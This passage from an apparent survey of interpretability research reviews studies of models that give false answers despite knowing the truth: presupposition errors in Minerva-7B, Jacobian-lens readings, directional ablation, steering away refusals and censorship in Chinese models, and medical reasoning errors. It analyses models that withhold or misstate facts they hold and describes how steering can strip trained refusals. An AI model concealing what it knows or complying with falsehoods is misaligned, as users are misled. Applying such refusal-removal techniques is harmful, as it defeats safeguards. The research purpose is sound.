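A common way to catch false answers is to measure how certain the model is. A model that lacks the fact is expected to spread its probability over several guesses, so it should abstain when the spread is wide. This approach misses some errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer, because it makes them with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues call these cases "certainty misalignment".

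They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. To compute semantic entropy, they drew several answers, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the model's probability was spread over the groups. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated false answers from right ones, using equal numbers of both so that the rarity of errors would not make the cutoff more lenient.

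Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were above the cutoff, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For Mistral, 17.6% of these errors on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions were above it when measured by first-token probability. With semantic entropy, the figures were 11.2% and 20.0%.

Any cutoff will put some errors in the wrong group, so these percentages alone prove little. Comparing prompts gives better evidence. On Natural Questions, using first-token probability, of the questions where Llama made a confident error under at least one of two prompts, an average of 25.7% were confident errors under both. For randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 5.1%. The model tends to be confidently wrong about the same questions, which is hard to explain as noise.

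Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it more certain of its errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors despite knowledge had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or more. Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, which is a third of its size.

The team then checked how well existing methods caught the confident errors. Methods that abstain when sampled answers disagree, or when the model's probabilities are low, were accurate overall but did much worse on these errors. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer worked worst. A probe on the activations did only slightly worse on these errors than it did overall. Training the probe on a larger share of confident errors improved on existing methods by 1% to 5%.

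A method's average score can therefore hide its failure on the errors users are most likely to believe. Low certainty also doesn't reliably show which repair an answer needs, because an error can be confident or hesitant whether or not the model has the fact.

When the probes in this comparison detect an error, they make the model abstain. This is safe, but if the model knows the answer, it withholds a correct answer, such as "Polar bear", that is still in the weights. The team does not report steering results for confident errors separately, so it is unclear whether steering could recover these answers. It may be harder, because when a model puts 90% of its probability on a false answer, the true one can have at most 10%, and closing that gap takes stronger steering than closing a narrow one. In the tuning run, stronger steering at the attention heads also turned more right answers wrong.

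## A falsehood in the question, with the true answer still readable inside

Simhi and colleagues put unusual instructions or stories around a fair question, but a question can also contain a falsehood. In "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the capital is wrong, and a model that replies with London's population leaves the error uncorrected.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, put questions like this to Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-weight model that the Sapienza NLP group trained from scratch on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They then looked for the true answer in the model's activations and tried to make the model state it by removing the false one.

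They took 25 well-known facts, paired each with a falsehood, and wrote five Italian prompts for each pair. One prompt presupposed the falsehood, as in the London question. The others credited it to an invented source, presented it as the consensus, stated it as a premise or built it into a leading question. Minerva gave false answers to 29 of the 125 prompts. Eighteen of those answers came from the 25 prompts that presupposed the falsehood, and the other four kinds produced between one and four each. Minerva also correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises.

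Davide and Collovà conclude that Minerva corrects a falsehood when someone asks for the truth, and accepts it when the question is about something else. But most of the presupposed prompts both presupposed the falsehood and asked for a population, a length or a year, while the other four kinds of prompt ended by asking for the true name. Six of the presupposed prompts did ask for the true name, such as "Who wrote Manzoni's *Divine Comedy*?" The appendix tables, when matched up, show that Minerva gave false answers to four of those six and to 14 of the other 19. Six prompts are very few, but they suggest that presupposing the falsehood matters more than changing the subject.

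### How the Jacobian lens turns an activation into words

To find out whether the true name was present while the model gave the false one, Davide and Collovà used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026. An older method, the logit lens, takes the output step that scores every token after the last layer and applies it directly to a middle layer. This works near the output but often fails earlier, because middle layers do not yet hold information in the form the output step expects. The Jacobian lens adds a translation:

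1. Run the model on ordinary text. At one middle layer, work out how a tiny change to each number in the activation would change each number in the final activation, both for the same token and for later ones. The table of these sensitivities is a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over many texts and positions. This gives one fixed matrix for the layer, J.
3. To read a new activation h, multiply it by J. The product estimates what h contributes to the final activations.
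4. Put the product through the model's own output step and sort the tokens by score.

As an invented example, suppose an activation has only two numbers. Let h be (2, 1), and let J turn it into (3 × 2 + 1 × 1, 2 × 1) = (7, 2). If the output step takes the first number as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "London", Paris ranks first. Each word also has its own direction in the middle layer, (3, 1) for Paris and (0, 2) for London, and its score is the dot product of that direction with h. These directions allow the lens to be used for steering as well as reading.

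Because J is an average, the lens shows what an activation "is disposed to say across contexts", as Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) put it in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, which may differ from its effect in the prompt at hand. They also found that the approximation gets worse the further a layer is from the output. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) worked out that averaging favors directions whose effects are strong, steady from token to token and similar across texts. Effects that depend on the particular text tend to cancel, and the average need not resemble the Jacobian for any single prompt. So a fact encoded in an activation could affect the output without appearing in the lens's list.

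The lens also reads only single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B has to work out "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". The lens shows "black" in eighth place, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee". Davide and Collovà therefore built their 125 prompts from names that are single tokens in Minerva's vocabulary, and set aside 15 further prompts that failed this condition. Single-token names tend to be common, so the facts are easier than a random sample would be.

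### Verbalized, suppressed and not represented

Davide and Collovà sort each answer into one of three classes:

- **Verbalized:** the model states the true name.
- **Suppressed:** the model gives the falsehood, but the true name ranks in the lens's top ten somewhere in layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32.
- **Not represented:** the model gives the falsehood, and the true name never reaches the top ten in those layers.

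Of the 125 answers, 96 were verbalized, 25 suppressed and four not represented. All 18 errors on presupposed prompts were suppressed. Minerva has a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens, so a word picked at random would very rarely reach the top ten, even across eleven layers. The result doesn't depend much on the cutoff. Raising it from ten to 25 leaves the number of suppressed answers unchanged, and lowering it to five reduces the number to 20, though the true name ranked first in only five cases.

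The label "not represented" can't mean here that Minerva didn't know the fact. According to the appendix, it stated each of the 25 facts correctly in answer to at least one of the five prompts about it. Three of the four "not represented" errors concern who wrote the *Divine Comedy*, who painted the Mona Lisa and who built the first nuclear reactor, and Minerva correctly named Dante, Leonardo and Fermi in other answers. A single right answer could be a guess, but Minerva named Fermi in answer to four of the five prompts about the reactor, even though each of them suggested Volta.

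All 29 false answers are errors despite knowledge by the usual test of asking several times. The lens found the known answer in 25 of them and missed it in four. The experiment can't show how often the lens would "find" an answer that the model doesn't know, because it includes no facts that the model doesn't know. Davide and Collovà accept that a missing word is never evidence of a missing concept. They also report the "not represented" cases inconsistently, with four in the results but six in the limitations section, which attributes five of the six to names that take more than one token.

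The plain logit lens showed the true name in 21 of the 29 errors. In layers 19 to 29, the two lenses disagreed only four times. The Jacobian lens did better each time, but this could be chance (p = 0.125). The Minerva lens may also have been noisier than necessary, because Davide and Collovà fitted it on 100 passages of Italian Wikipedia, while Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts.

### Removing the false word

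For each of the 25 suppressed cases, Davide and Collovà used directional ablation to remove the lens's direction for the false word, such as "London", from the residual stream at every token in layers 19 to 29 while the model answered again. For comparison, they repeated this with random, unrelated-word and true-word directions. Two people rated the answers from the false-word and random runs without knowing which was which. An automatic check looked for the true name in the unrelated-word and true-word runs. It found no corrections, even though it tends to overcount them.

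| Direction removed | Answers changed | Corrected | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| False word | 22 of 25 | 11 | 3 |
| Random, same length | 7 of 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated word | 3 of 25 | 0 | not rated |
| True word | 12 of 25 | 0 | not rated |

When asked what year Newton published his theory of relativity, the model now named Einstein. When asked the length of the Po, "the river that crosses Verona", it now named the Adige. Three answers, including the one about London, got worse because the model stopped answering questions it had previously answered wrongly but informatively. Another five improved only in part. The raters agreed on whether the answer was corrected in 21 of the 25 cases and settled the other four by written rules.

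With 25 cases, the true correction rate could be anywhere from 27% to 63%. The cases also overlap, since four of the eleven corrections are the same fact, that the kidneys and not the liver filter the blood, under four kinds of prompt. Counting each fact once leaves eight facts corrected out of 20. The intervention still outperforms the random direction, because chance would produce an eight-to-zero split only about once in 128 tries. The overlap does more to limit how far the result generalizes, because outside the presupposed prompts the intervention corrected only the answer about the kidneys.

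The controls differ in how much they prove. Davide and Collovà argue that removing the true word disturbed the model about as much as removing the false one, so disturbance alone can't explain the corrections. But 12 changed answers is not close to 22, and removing the true word was unlikely to make the model say it. In a separate check, they removed the true word's direction on 116 questions the model had answered correctly, and 17 answers stayed correct. The random and unrelated directions are fairer comparisons. Removing them changed ten answers in total and corrected none, so the false word does seem to matter. A stricter control would have removed a related word from the same question, such as "France".

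Davide and Collovà built each direction from the false word, so it contained no information about the true word except that it wasn't the false one. The answers "Einstein" and "Adige" must have come from Minerva's weights or, in some cases, from luck.

The answers came from the weights, but the model had not necessarily retrieved them already when it gave the false ones. Davide and Collovà removed the direction at every token, including those where the prompt itself said "London". This may have erased the false word from the model's representation of the question, so that the model answered a question about "the capital of France" and retrieved Paris in the ordinary way. Removing the direction only after the end of the question would help show whether the model had already retrieved the true answer or did so only because the false word was gone. Neither possibility undermines the claim that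 Minerva knew the facts.

The method can repair an answer only if someone first identifies the false word in the question, and a user who knew that "London" was the mistake could rewrite the question instead. Davide and Collovà identified the word by hand for each question. That may be part of why they corrected 44% of the errors, a larger share than Simhi and colleagues did with fixed vectors, although the models, questions and causes of error also differ.

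### Why a direction can be easy to read and useless to remove

Davide and Collovà also trained a probe to distinguish prompts with a false premise from prompts with a true one. They used 640 prompts about 64 other facts, in pairs that differed only in the name. The probe was right 77% of the time at layer 10, its best layer. When they removed the probe's direction in the 25 suppressed cases, only three answers changed. The automatic check found no restored answer, and the team judged that so few changes didn't need rating. They conclude that reading a property from activations does not give control over what the model says.

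The lens derives a word's direction from how changing an activation affects the output, so a change along that direction will usually move the word's score. The Mona Lisa answer shows how direct this effect is. With "Leonardo" removed, Minerva wrote that an Italian artist "named Italian painter" had painted it, which kept the sentence and the nationality but lost the name. A probe's direction comes from labels, so later layers may not use it.

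However, the comparison is less fair than the conclusion suggests. Removing the probe's direction also removes any information it carries about the premise being false. If Minerva did use that information, it would presumably use it to object to the question, so removing it should make objections rarer. We would therefore expect to see no corrections whether or not the direction affects the output. The natural way to attempt a repair would have been to push the activations toward "false premise", but Davide and Collovà do not report trying this.

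They also removed the direction in layers 19 to 29, where the probe's accuracy was only about 61%. By then, the layers in between may already have used whatever the probe detected at layer 10. So the experiment shows that removing this direction late in the network had almost no effect, but it doesn't show what adding it or changing it earlier would do.

There is independent evidence that the best layer to read from is often not the best layer to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares two ways of choosing a layer for steering Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained translation for each layer, improved readings in the middle layers. But the layer where the plain logit lens read best was the best or nearly the best layer to steer for four of five kinds of task, while the layer chosen using the tuned lens was right for only one.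 For analogies, the tuned lens layer was three layers too early, and steering there achieved 8% of the possible effect.

The Minerva study found a similar result when comparing lenses. Removing the logit-lens direction for the false word restored the true name in 12 cases, and removing the Jacobian direction restored it in 13, by the same automatic check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists being useful for intervention as an advantage of the Jacobian lens that the logit lens largely lacks. On Minerva, the Jacobian lens's translation helped somewhat with finding the true name but made no measurable difference to removing the false one.

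### Belief or association

Davide and Collovà describe a suppressed case as one where the model knows the truth but complies with the lie. They suspect that Minerva's later training, mostly on English data, taught it to go along with users. They have not run the same questions on the model from before that training, so this remains a guess.

The word "Paris" could also rank highly just because the prompt mentions the capital of France, so a readable word may be only an association. Minerva gives some evidence for this. At about layer 5, the lens applied to a question about the Mona Lisa shows the names of several competing painters, and they can't all be the answer stored in the model. The true name also typically first enters the top ten at layer 5. Readings that early are unreliable, but later ones also need to be compared with equally related wrong names, and that comparison is missing.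 If "Madrid" and "Rome" reach the top ten as often as "Paris" does, the lens is picking up the topic rather than a stored answer.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) points out that directions for different words overlap. The lens is therefore likely to give other words high scores alongside the true answer. The meaning of a reading also depends on which words the researcher looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used lens readings to predict whether a model would go on to write a certain marker. One readout had a median AUC of 0.531 over four sets of prompts, barely better than guessing, while a readout with an extended word list reached 0.717.

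A model's belief in a statement should affect more than one word of its output. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to treat any statement inside a special tag as true, and they needed a practical definition of belief to find out how deep the effect went. They tested whether a model uses the statement in work that depends on it, such as fixing code or making an estimate several steps removed. They also tested whether it holds to the statement when a user says that authoritative sources disagree, and whether it objects when a question assumes the opposite.

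A model can pass some of these tests and fail others, so a statement like "the model believes Paris is the capital" is too coarse to describe its behavior. The trained version of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, used many tagged falsehoods in estimates nearly as often as models that had each been trained on thousands of documents about a single falsehood, but it gave them up more easily under pressure. The last test is the presupposed prompt in reverse. Minerva's hold on its facts is weak by that standard, because it left the opposite claim uncorrected in 18 of 25 questions, though it could state the truth when asked another way.

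Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" instead of the answer. In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared far more strongly when the prompt contained a false statement than when it contained none. In the trained model, they appeared no more strongly than for a true statement. Researchers could use the lens in the same way on Minerva's 25 suppressed cases. If the Italian words for "false" or "wrong" appeared more strongly when the prompt called London the capital of France, the model would be detecting an error, which the association between France and Paris alone does not explain.

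Gong and colleagues give an example of a conflict that was represented inside a model but missing from its answer. They extended the lens to whole phrases and gave a model two versions of a puzzle about ages, one of which contradicted itself. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. The extended lens read out "contradiction between the statements" on the contradictory version and "youngest person" on the consistent one.

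A model might register the truth without using it in its answer. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) tests for this in small networks whose modules send each other messages. In one example, the original text has Jeff holding a football in a room and Bill in a hospital. In a second text, Bill holds the football and is in a kitchen. The researchers copy the message about who holds the football from the second text into the first, then ask where the ball is. A network that ignores the message will answer "room", one that passes on a finished answer will answer "kitchen", and one that combines the message with its own memory will answer "hospital". The main models answered "hospital" in 97% of cases. Two other models barely relied on the messages, and deleting them left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct.

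Lens directions can pass a test of this kind in ordinary language models. When Gong and colleagues swapped one concept for another inside a model, its answers shifted toward those that fit the replacement. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports similar effects from changes along single-word directions.

Nobody has reported such a swap for Minerva's suppressed answers, but a researcher could remove "London" from the question about the capital of France and, at the same time, exchange the direction for "Paris" with the one for "Berlin". If the model then gives the population of Berlin, it was using the "Paris" that the lens picked up. If it gives the population of Paris, it must have worked out the capital by some other route, and the word the lens picked up played little part in the answer.

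## Political history in censored Chinese models

Minerva's errors came from the wording of the questions, but a developer can also train a model to withhold the truth on chosen subjects. Chinese companies do this for topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which the army crushed. When asked about these topics, their models refuse, answer vaguely or give the government's version of events.

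Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, argues that this training leaves the facts in the weights. In Frank's account, a model first detects a sensitive topic, and a learned step called routing then determines whether it answers, refuses or gives the official line. If so, the model's false answers on these topics are errors despite knowledge, and steering should be able to correct them.

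Censored political history is a good test of when steering can restore a true answer because the facts are public and widely written about. Researchers can check the answers, and a model trained on text from many countries has probably seen the facts. Censors also choose subjects for political reasons, not for their obscurity. But a developer could filter the facts out of the training text, leaving nothing for steering to restore, so researchers still have to show that a model knows them.

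Frank reports that GLM-Z1, a 9-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 political questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused three or four of 16 questions (Frank's tables differ), on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Its other Chinese answers averaged 3.75 on an automated judge's scale of official framing, where 1 is neutral and 5 is pure propaganda. The English answers show that the model has the facts even when it refuses to answer in Chinese.

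Frank steered four other models instead of GLM-Z1: its sibling GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and, for comparison, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, a Western model. Frank did not first establish what each model knew, question by question, as Simhi and colleagues did with trivia.

Frank's probes don't fill this gap, because they test whether a model represents a question as politically sensitive, not whether it knows the answer. The probes separated politically sensitive prompts from control prompts with 100% accuracy in every model, but they did just as well on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and thousands of numbers per activation, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling. In a better test, Frank trained the probe on five topics and tried it on a sixth. Its accuracy at the best layer was 94% to 100% across eight models, so the models represent political sensitivity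 in general.

### What happened when Frank removed the direction

Frank built a difference-in-means direction from 24 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects and 24 matched prompts on other subjects, then applied directional ablation. Frank uses "confabulation" broadly, to cover both specific false answers and generic filler that no longer addresses the topic.

| Type of answer | Panel before (32 answers) | Panel after (32 answers) | Qwen3-8B after (96 answers) |
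|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 1% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 0% |
| Evasive | 18.8% | 12.5% | 1% |
| Wrong event | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| All confabulation, as Frank counts it | 15.6% | 12.5% | 72% |

Frank contrasts Qwen3-8B with the panel, which pools answers from several models. None of the panel's models named a wrong event. Qwen3-8B named Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism. Only one of Qwen3-8B's 96 answers was accurate.

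Frank concludes that removing the direction makes most models simply answer the question, but the panel is weak evidence for that. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, and evasive answers fell from six to four. These changes are small given that two human raters disagreed about how to classify 19 of the 96 panel answers (which include 32 from another intervention).

GLM-4, DeepSeek and Phi also had little censorship to undo. In separate tests, they refused at most about one in ten political prompts without steering, and GLM-4 answered 88% of sensitive questions accurately even in Chinese. The panel results suggest that steering did these models little harm, but they can't show that it restored many censored facts.

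The 72% for Qwen3-8B also needs correcting. Frank describes it as the share of answers with a wrong event or a wrong date, but the detailed figures are 39% for wrong events and 20% for wrong dates, or 59% in total. The total reaches 72%, allowing for rounding, only if it includes the 14% of answers that were generic filler. Another 19% were garbled. Even at 59%, most of the answers were fabrications.

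Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B represents its policy on a topic and its knowledge of that topic along the same direction. Removing "this is sensitive" would then also remove the information that Tiananmen is in China and that the protests took place in 1989. In the other models, the direction would represent only the policy, so removing it would leave their knowledge intact.

### Removing a direction and reversing it

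This explanation assumes that the intervention removed the direction, but in Qwen3-8B it did more than that. Frank's formula multiplies the part to be subtracted by a strength α:

h' = h − α(h·v̂)v̂

The component left along the direction is (1 − α) times the original. At α = 1 nothing is left, which is plain directional ablation. At α = 2 the component points the opposite way at its original size, and at α = 8 it does so at seven times that size. If h is (3, 4) and v̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4) at α = 1, (−3, 4) at α = 2 and (−21, 4) at α = 8.

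Frank tested Qwen3-8B at strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20. All of these strengths reversed the direction, so Frank did not test what happens when Qwen3-8B only loses the component.

A large reversal can damage information along other directions, because transformer layers rescale an activation to a standard size before using it. If one component grows, the rescaling shrinks the others. Suppose an activation has length 1 and a component of 0.1 along the political direction.

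| Strength α | Component along the direction | Total length | Size of everything else after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 8 | −0.7 | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| 20 | −1.9 | 2.14 | 0.46 |

At a strength of 20, everything else in the activation is less than half its normal size. This may include information about the place, the year and the people involved, so the model may still write fluent sentences about history but have too little information to identify the event. Frank notes that coherence suffers at this strength.

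Sorting the 96 answers by steering strength would help distinguish the two explanations. If knowledge and policy share a direction, wrong events should already be common at α = 1. Answers at that strength should be mostly correct if the cause is overshooting, with errors increasing as the strength rises. Frank pools the strengths, so readers can't tell from the published figures which pattern occurred.

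The comparison with the panel has the same problem. Frank tried a range of strengths on all four models in the exploratory phase but reports the values only for Qwen3-8B, and reports no strength for the panel. If the panel models were steered more weakly than Qwen3-8B, that may partly explain why their results differ. A fair comparison would change each model's activations by the same proportion of their size.

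Some evidence suggests that general damage is not the whole explanation. Frank also ablated a different direction in Qwen3-8B that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Of 48 answers to political questions, 15% were garbled, nearly as many as after ablating the political direction, but none named a wrong event and only 6% gave a wrong date. The garbling therefore looks like general damage, but the wrong events seem specific to ablating the political direction.

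Yet the same α may not produce the same amount of change in both cases, because the change depends on how far the activation extends along each direction, which Frank doesn't report. Random directions change the activation even less. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 1/64 of an activation's length, so even α = 20 moves the activation by only about a third of its length. In the invented example, the political direction moves it by twice its length. Frank tested random directions, along with directions for sentiment and formality, to check whether refusals disappeared, not whether the answers contained wrong events.

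Frank repeated part of the Qwen3-8B experiment because the original had used some of the same Tiananmen questions both to choose the steering strength and to test it. In the repeat, a strength of 2 was enough at four of the six layers. But the model hadn't refused any of the ten test questions without steering, so the repeat couldn't show that steering removed refusals. Checking the answers at a strength of 2 for wrong events would have been more informative, because that was the weakest steering applied to Qwen3-8B.

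### What else the political direction contains

Pearl Harbor and Waterloo are both wrong answers, and neither is an event in Chinese history. The controls Frank used to build the direction were also about subjects outside the censored Chinese topics, so the difference between the two sets of prompts partly reflects subject as well as censorship. Reversing the direction could therefore push the model toward well-known events outside China. Nobody has tested this, but it would explain why Qwen3-8B produced famous foreign battles instead of random text.

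On this reading, the overlap between topic and policy comes from the choice of prompts and is little evidence of how Qwen3-8B stores history. This fits Frank's finding that the direction that reduced refusals on Tiananmen questions from 100% to zero was specific to that topic, while a direction built from eight topics reduced refusals on a wider set of questions only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. A Tiananmen direction may work well partly because it changes which topic the model identifies in the question. Frank removed components related to mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety from the direction, but not those related to Chinese history.

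The direction for the other models probably had the same flaw, so the choice of prompts alone can't explain why those models named no wrong events. The choice of prompts and a difference in strength could together explain it.

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) avoided much of this problem in its work on Qwen models. One of its training sets compared 579 sensitive questions about Chinese politics with 562 ordinary questions about China. Because both groups of questions are about China, much of the general subject cancels out.

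They also added small amounts of steering at several layers instead of one large change. In some settings, they measured the component to be removed relative to a neutral starting point rather than zero, since ordinary text may also have a component along the steering direction. Among settings that removed enough refusals, they chose the one that least changed the probabilities the model gave to its answers in 128 ordinary conversations. This check should penalise settings that damage the model's general use of language.

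With this method, Qwen3-Next-80B, a much larger model than Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing most politically sensitive questions and scored nearly as well as before on general benchmarks. The method also worked on a 4-billion-weight model. García-Ferrero and colleagues' judge counted official framing and evasion as refusals, so replacing a refusal with propaganda didn't count as an improvement. But the judge didn't check whether each answer was factually correct, so the result shows that steering can remove censorship from a Qwen model with little loss of general ability, but not that it restores true answers.

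Even if Frank's explanation is correct, the component along the direction is a single number. At most it is a cue that later layers use to look up an event's place, date and participants in the weights. Steering can remove or distort the cue, but Qwen3-8B should be able to use the same facts again once the steering stops. A fabrication during steering may therefore mean that the intervention left the model unable to retrieve the fact, so it does not prove that the fact was never there.

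### Independent evidence that Qwen models know the history

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that censored Qwen models contain the missing facts. The researchers wrote questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. To build an answer key, they sampled 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, and split them into individual facts. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model. The resulting key has more than 1,500 facts for 90 test questions.

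They then asked each censored model every question ten times, and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it more often than they contradicted it. They recovered 26% of the facts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which is about the same size as the model Frank steered, and 73% after fine-tuning it on examples of general honesty.

The training examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the model those facts. Casademunt and colleagues also found that examples written by the censored models generally worked better than examples from Western models, which makes it unlikely that Western models had passed the facts on. Some general claims may be easy to guess, such as that a government restricted a religion, but it is much harder to guess that people remember Tiananmen with images of the "Goddess of Democracy", the statue that protesters put up in the square.

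Other methods needed no new training. Putting 16 accurate answers to unrelated questions in the prompt made the models' answers more truthful, and even ordinary conversations about other subjects helped. The models could also often recognise their own false answers when the team presented these as another model's work, judging them nearly as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini did.

None of the methods removed all the falsehoods, and even the best case above left 27% of the facts unrecovered. The model may never have learned those facts, or the methods may have failed to elicit them. The team also tried steering with a difference-in-means honesty vector, but it was not among the most effective methods. Someone who tried only steering could have underestimated the models' knowledge.

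The evidence in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (Sanchez, 2026) is closer to Frank's model. Sanchez tested Qwen3-8B-Base, the version Alibaba had not yet trained to act as an assistant, on 31 facts, comparing the probability of each true statement with those of false alternatives. The true statement ranked first for 14 facts, including eight of the nine that Sanchez classed as neutral.

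For Tiananmen, the neutral statement was that the government used military force against civilian protesters in 1989. The model gave it a log-probability 17.96 higher than the most probable false alternative, making it about 63 million times as probable (e^17.96). Longer statements usually get lower probabilities, but this one had at least as many words as the false alternatives, one of which described a patriotic celebration that ended peacefully. Ignorance of what happened at Tiananmen is therefore a poor explanation for the Pearl Harbor answer, unless the later training erased the fact.

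Sanchez's other results are weaker evidence of knowledge. The true statement ranked first for only one of five facts in the most provocative group, which Sanchez interprets as suppression. But the groups contain different facts, and the provocative Tiananmen item is about censorship today, not the events of 1989. The false alternatives follow official narratives, so a model that merely ranked critical statements higher would also score well. False but critical alternatives, such as one with the wrong year, would test knowledge more directly.

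Sanchez also trained a small add-on network, called an adapter, to raise the probability of the true statements. Its success on the 15 training statements can't count as recovery, since the training supplied the answers. With the 8-billion-weight model, the two adapter designs ranked the truth first for 11% and 23% of the remaining 16 statements. Sanchez compares this with 6.5% without an adapter, but the same model passed 45% of the full set in the other test, so it isn't clear that the adapter improved anything.

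Steering also failed in Sanchez's work, where none of 30 combinations of layer and strength corrected any of five facts in the 4-billion-weight base model. Sanchez attributes this to entanglement. The facts concerned subjects such as content moderation and financial fraud, not political history, and five failures on a smaller model are weak evidence for Frank's explanation.

Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), may be the most direct evidence that the strength and form of steering matter. Frank steered Qwen3-8B by adding or subtracting a fixed multiple of the political direction, instead of scaling each activation's existing component along it. As the strength increased, refusals of Tiananmen questions fell from 100% to zero. Automated judges labelled some of the resulting answers factual and others evasive. If those labels are right, Qwen3-8B can give true answers on censored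 subjects while steered along a political direction, even though it gave only one accurate answer in the earlier experiment. Frank calls the labels exploratory and checked only the division between refusals and other answers against human ratings.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal what it knows. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the reasoning that DeepSeek's model writes before an answer with the answer itself. A true fact that appears only in the reasoning is good evidence that the model knew it and left it out. When the model writes no reasoning, this comparison can't show whether it withheld something it knew. Cyberey and Evans (2025) give an example in *Steering the CensorShip* from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek built from a Qwen model. Asked to list possible alliances with healthcare workers who opposed zero-COVID measures, the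 model left its reasoning empty and praised China's measures.

Lifting censorship does not guarantee a true answer, even when it is done by retraining instead of steering. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer political questions and released the result as R1-1776. In an example from *R1dacted* (2025), R1-1776 describes the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989. GPT-4.1, as judge, rejected this claim and another that he co-wrote the Charter 08 manifesto, and rated the original DeepSeek R1's answer as more accurate. R1-1776 may have lacked the facts of Qin's life, or the retraining may have made it more likely to place any dissident at the best-known protest. The false biography is consistent with both explanations, but asking the original model for the same details in several neutral wordings could distinguish between them.

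## Medical errors and mistakes the model does not take back

Models also make mistakes on questions they usually answer correctly, even without censorship or a misleading prompt. A model asked ten times about the same patient may reach the right diagnosis eight times and reason its way to a wrong one twice. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested whether steering could correct such errors.

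The questions came from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each answered 10,178 of them ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu sorted the wrong attempts into three types:

- **Overthinking (OT):** the model got the question right in at least six of its ten attempts, but not in this one. This type made up 31.0% of Llama's wrong attempts.
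- **Knowledge Deficit (KD):** the attempt states a false medical fact (21.5%).
- **Reasoning Chain Break (RCB):** the facts are mostly right, but the logic connecting them fails (34.5%).

The rest were unclear. "Overthinking" is a slightly misleading name, because the classification barely depends on how much the model wrote. An attempt must be longer than 200 tokens to count, but over 99% of wrong attempts were.

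OT errors count as errors despite knowledge when knowledge is tested by asking the question several times. The standard here is six right answers out of ten, which is looser than the six out of six that Simhi and colleagues used. Random guessing among five options would meet this standard less than 1% of the time, but a model could also meet it by leaning toward the right option for a bad reason.

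The KD label is a poor indicator that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, chose between the KD and RCB labels. When two stronger Claude models checked a sample, each changed about 56% of the RCB labels to KD. A model may also get a fact wrong in one attempt and right in another.

### How well the errors can be read

Liu recorded Llama's activations at the last token of 12,000 finished attempts, half of them right and the other half split equally among the three error types. Probes distinguished right attempts from each type of error with 76% to 82% accuracy. Telling the error types apart was much harder, and a probe that sorted errors by type was right 51.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

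A probe that only had to separate OT errors from the other two types reached 71.6% accuracy. The abstract reports this as balanced accuracy, but according to the detailed results it is plain accuracy. A classifier that always answered "not OT" would score 66.7% on that measure. Balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, was 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe found only 34% of the OT errors.

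The probe's balanced accuracy was 54.4% at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Most of the signal the probe detects therefore appears while the model is writing its answer, which is late for a vector meant to prevent the error.

### Steering that broke as much as it corrected

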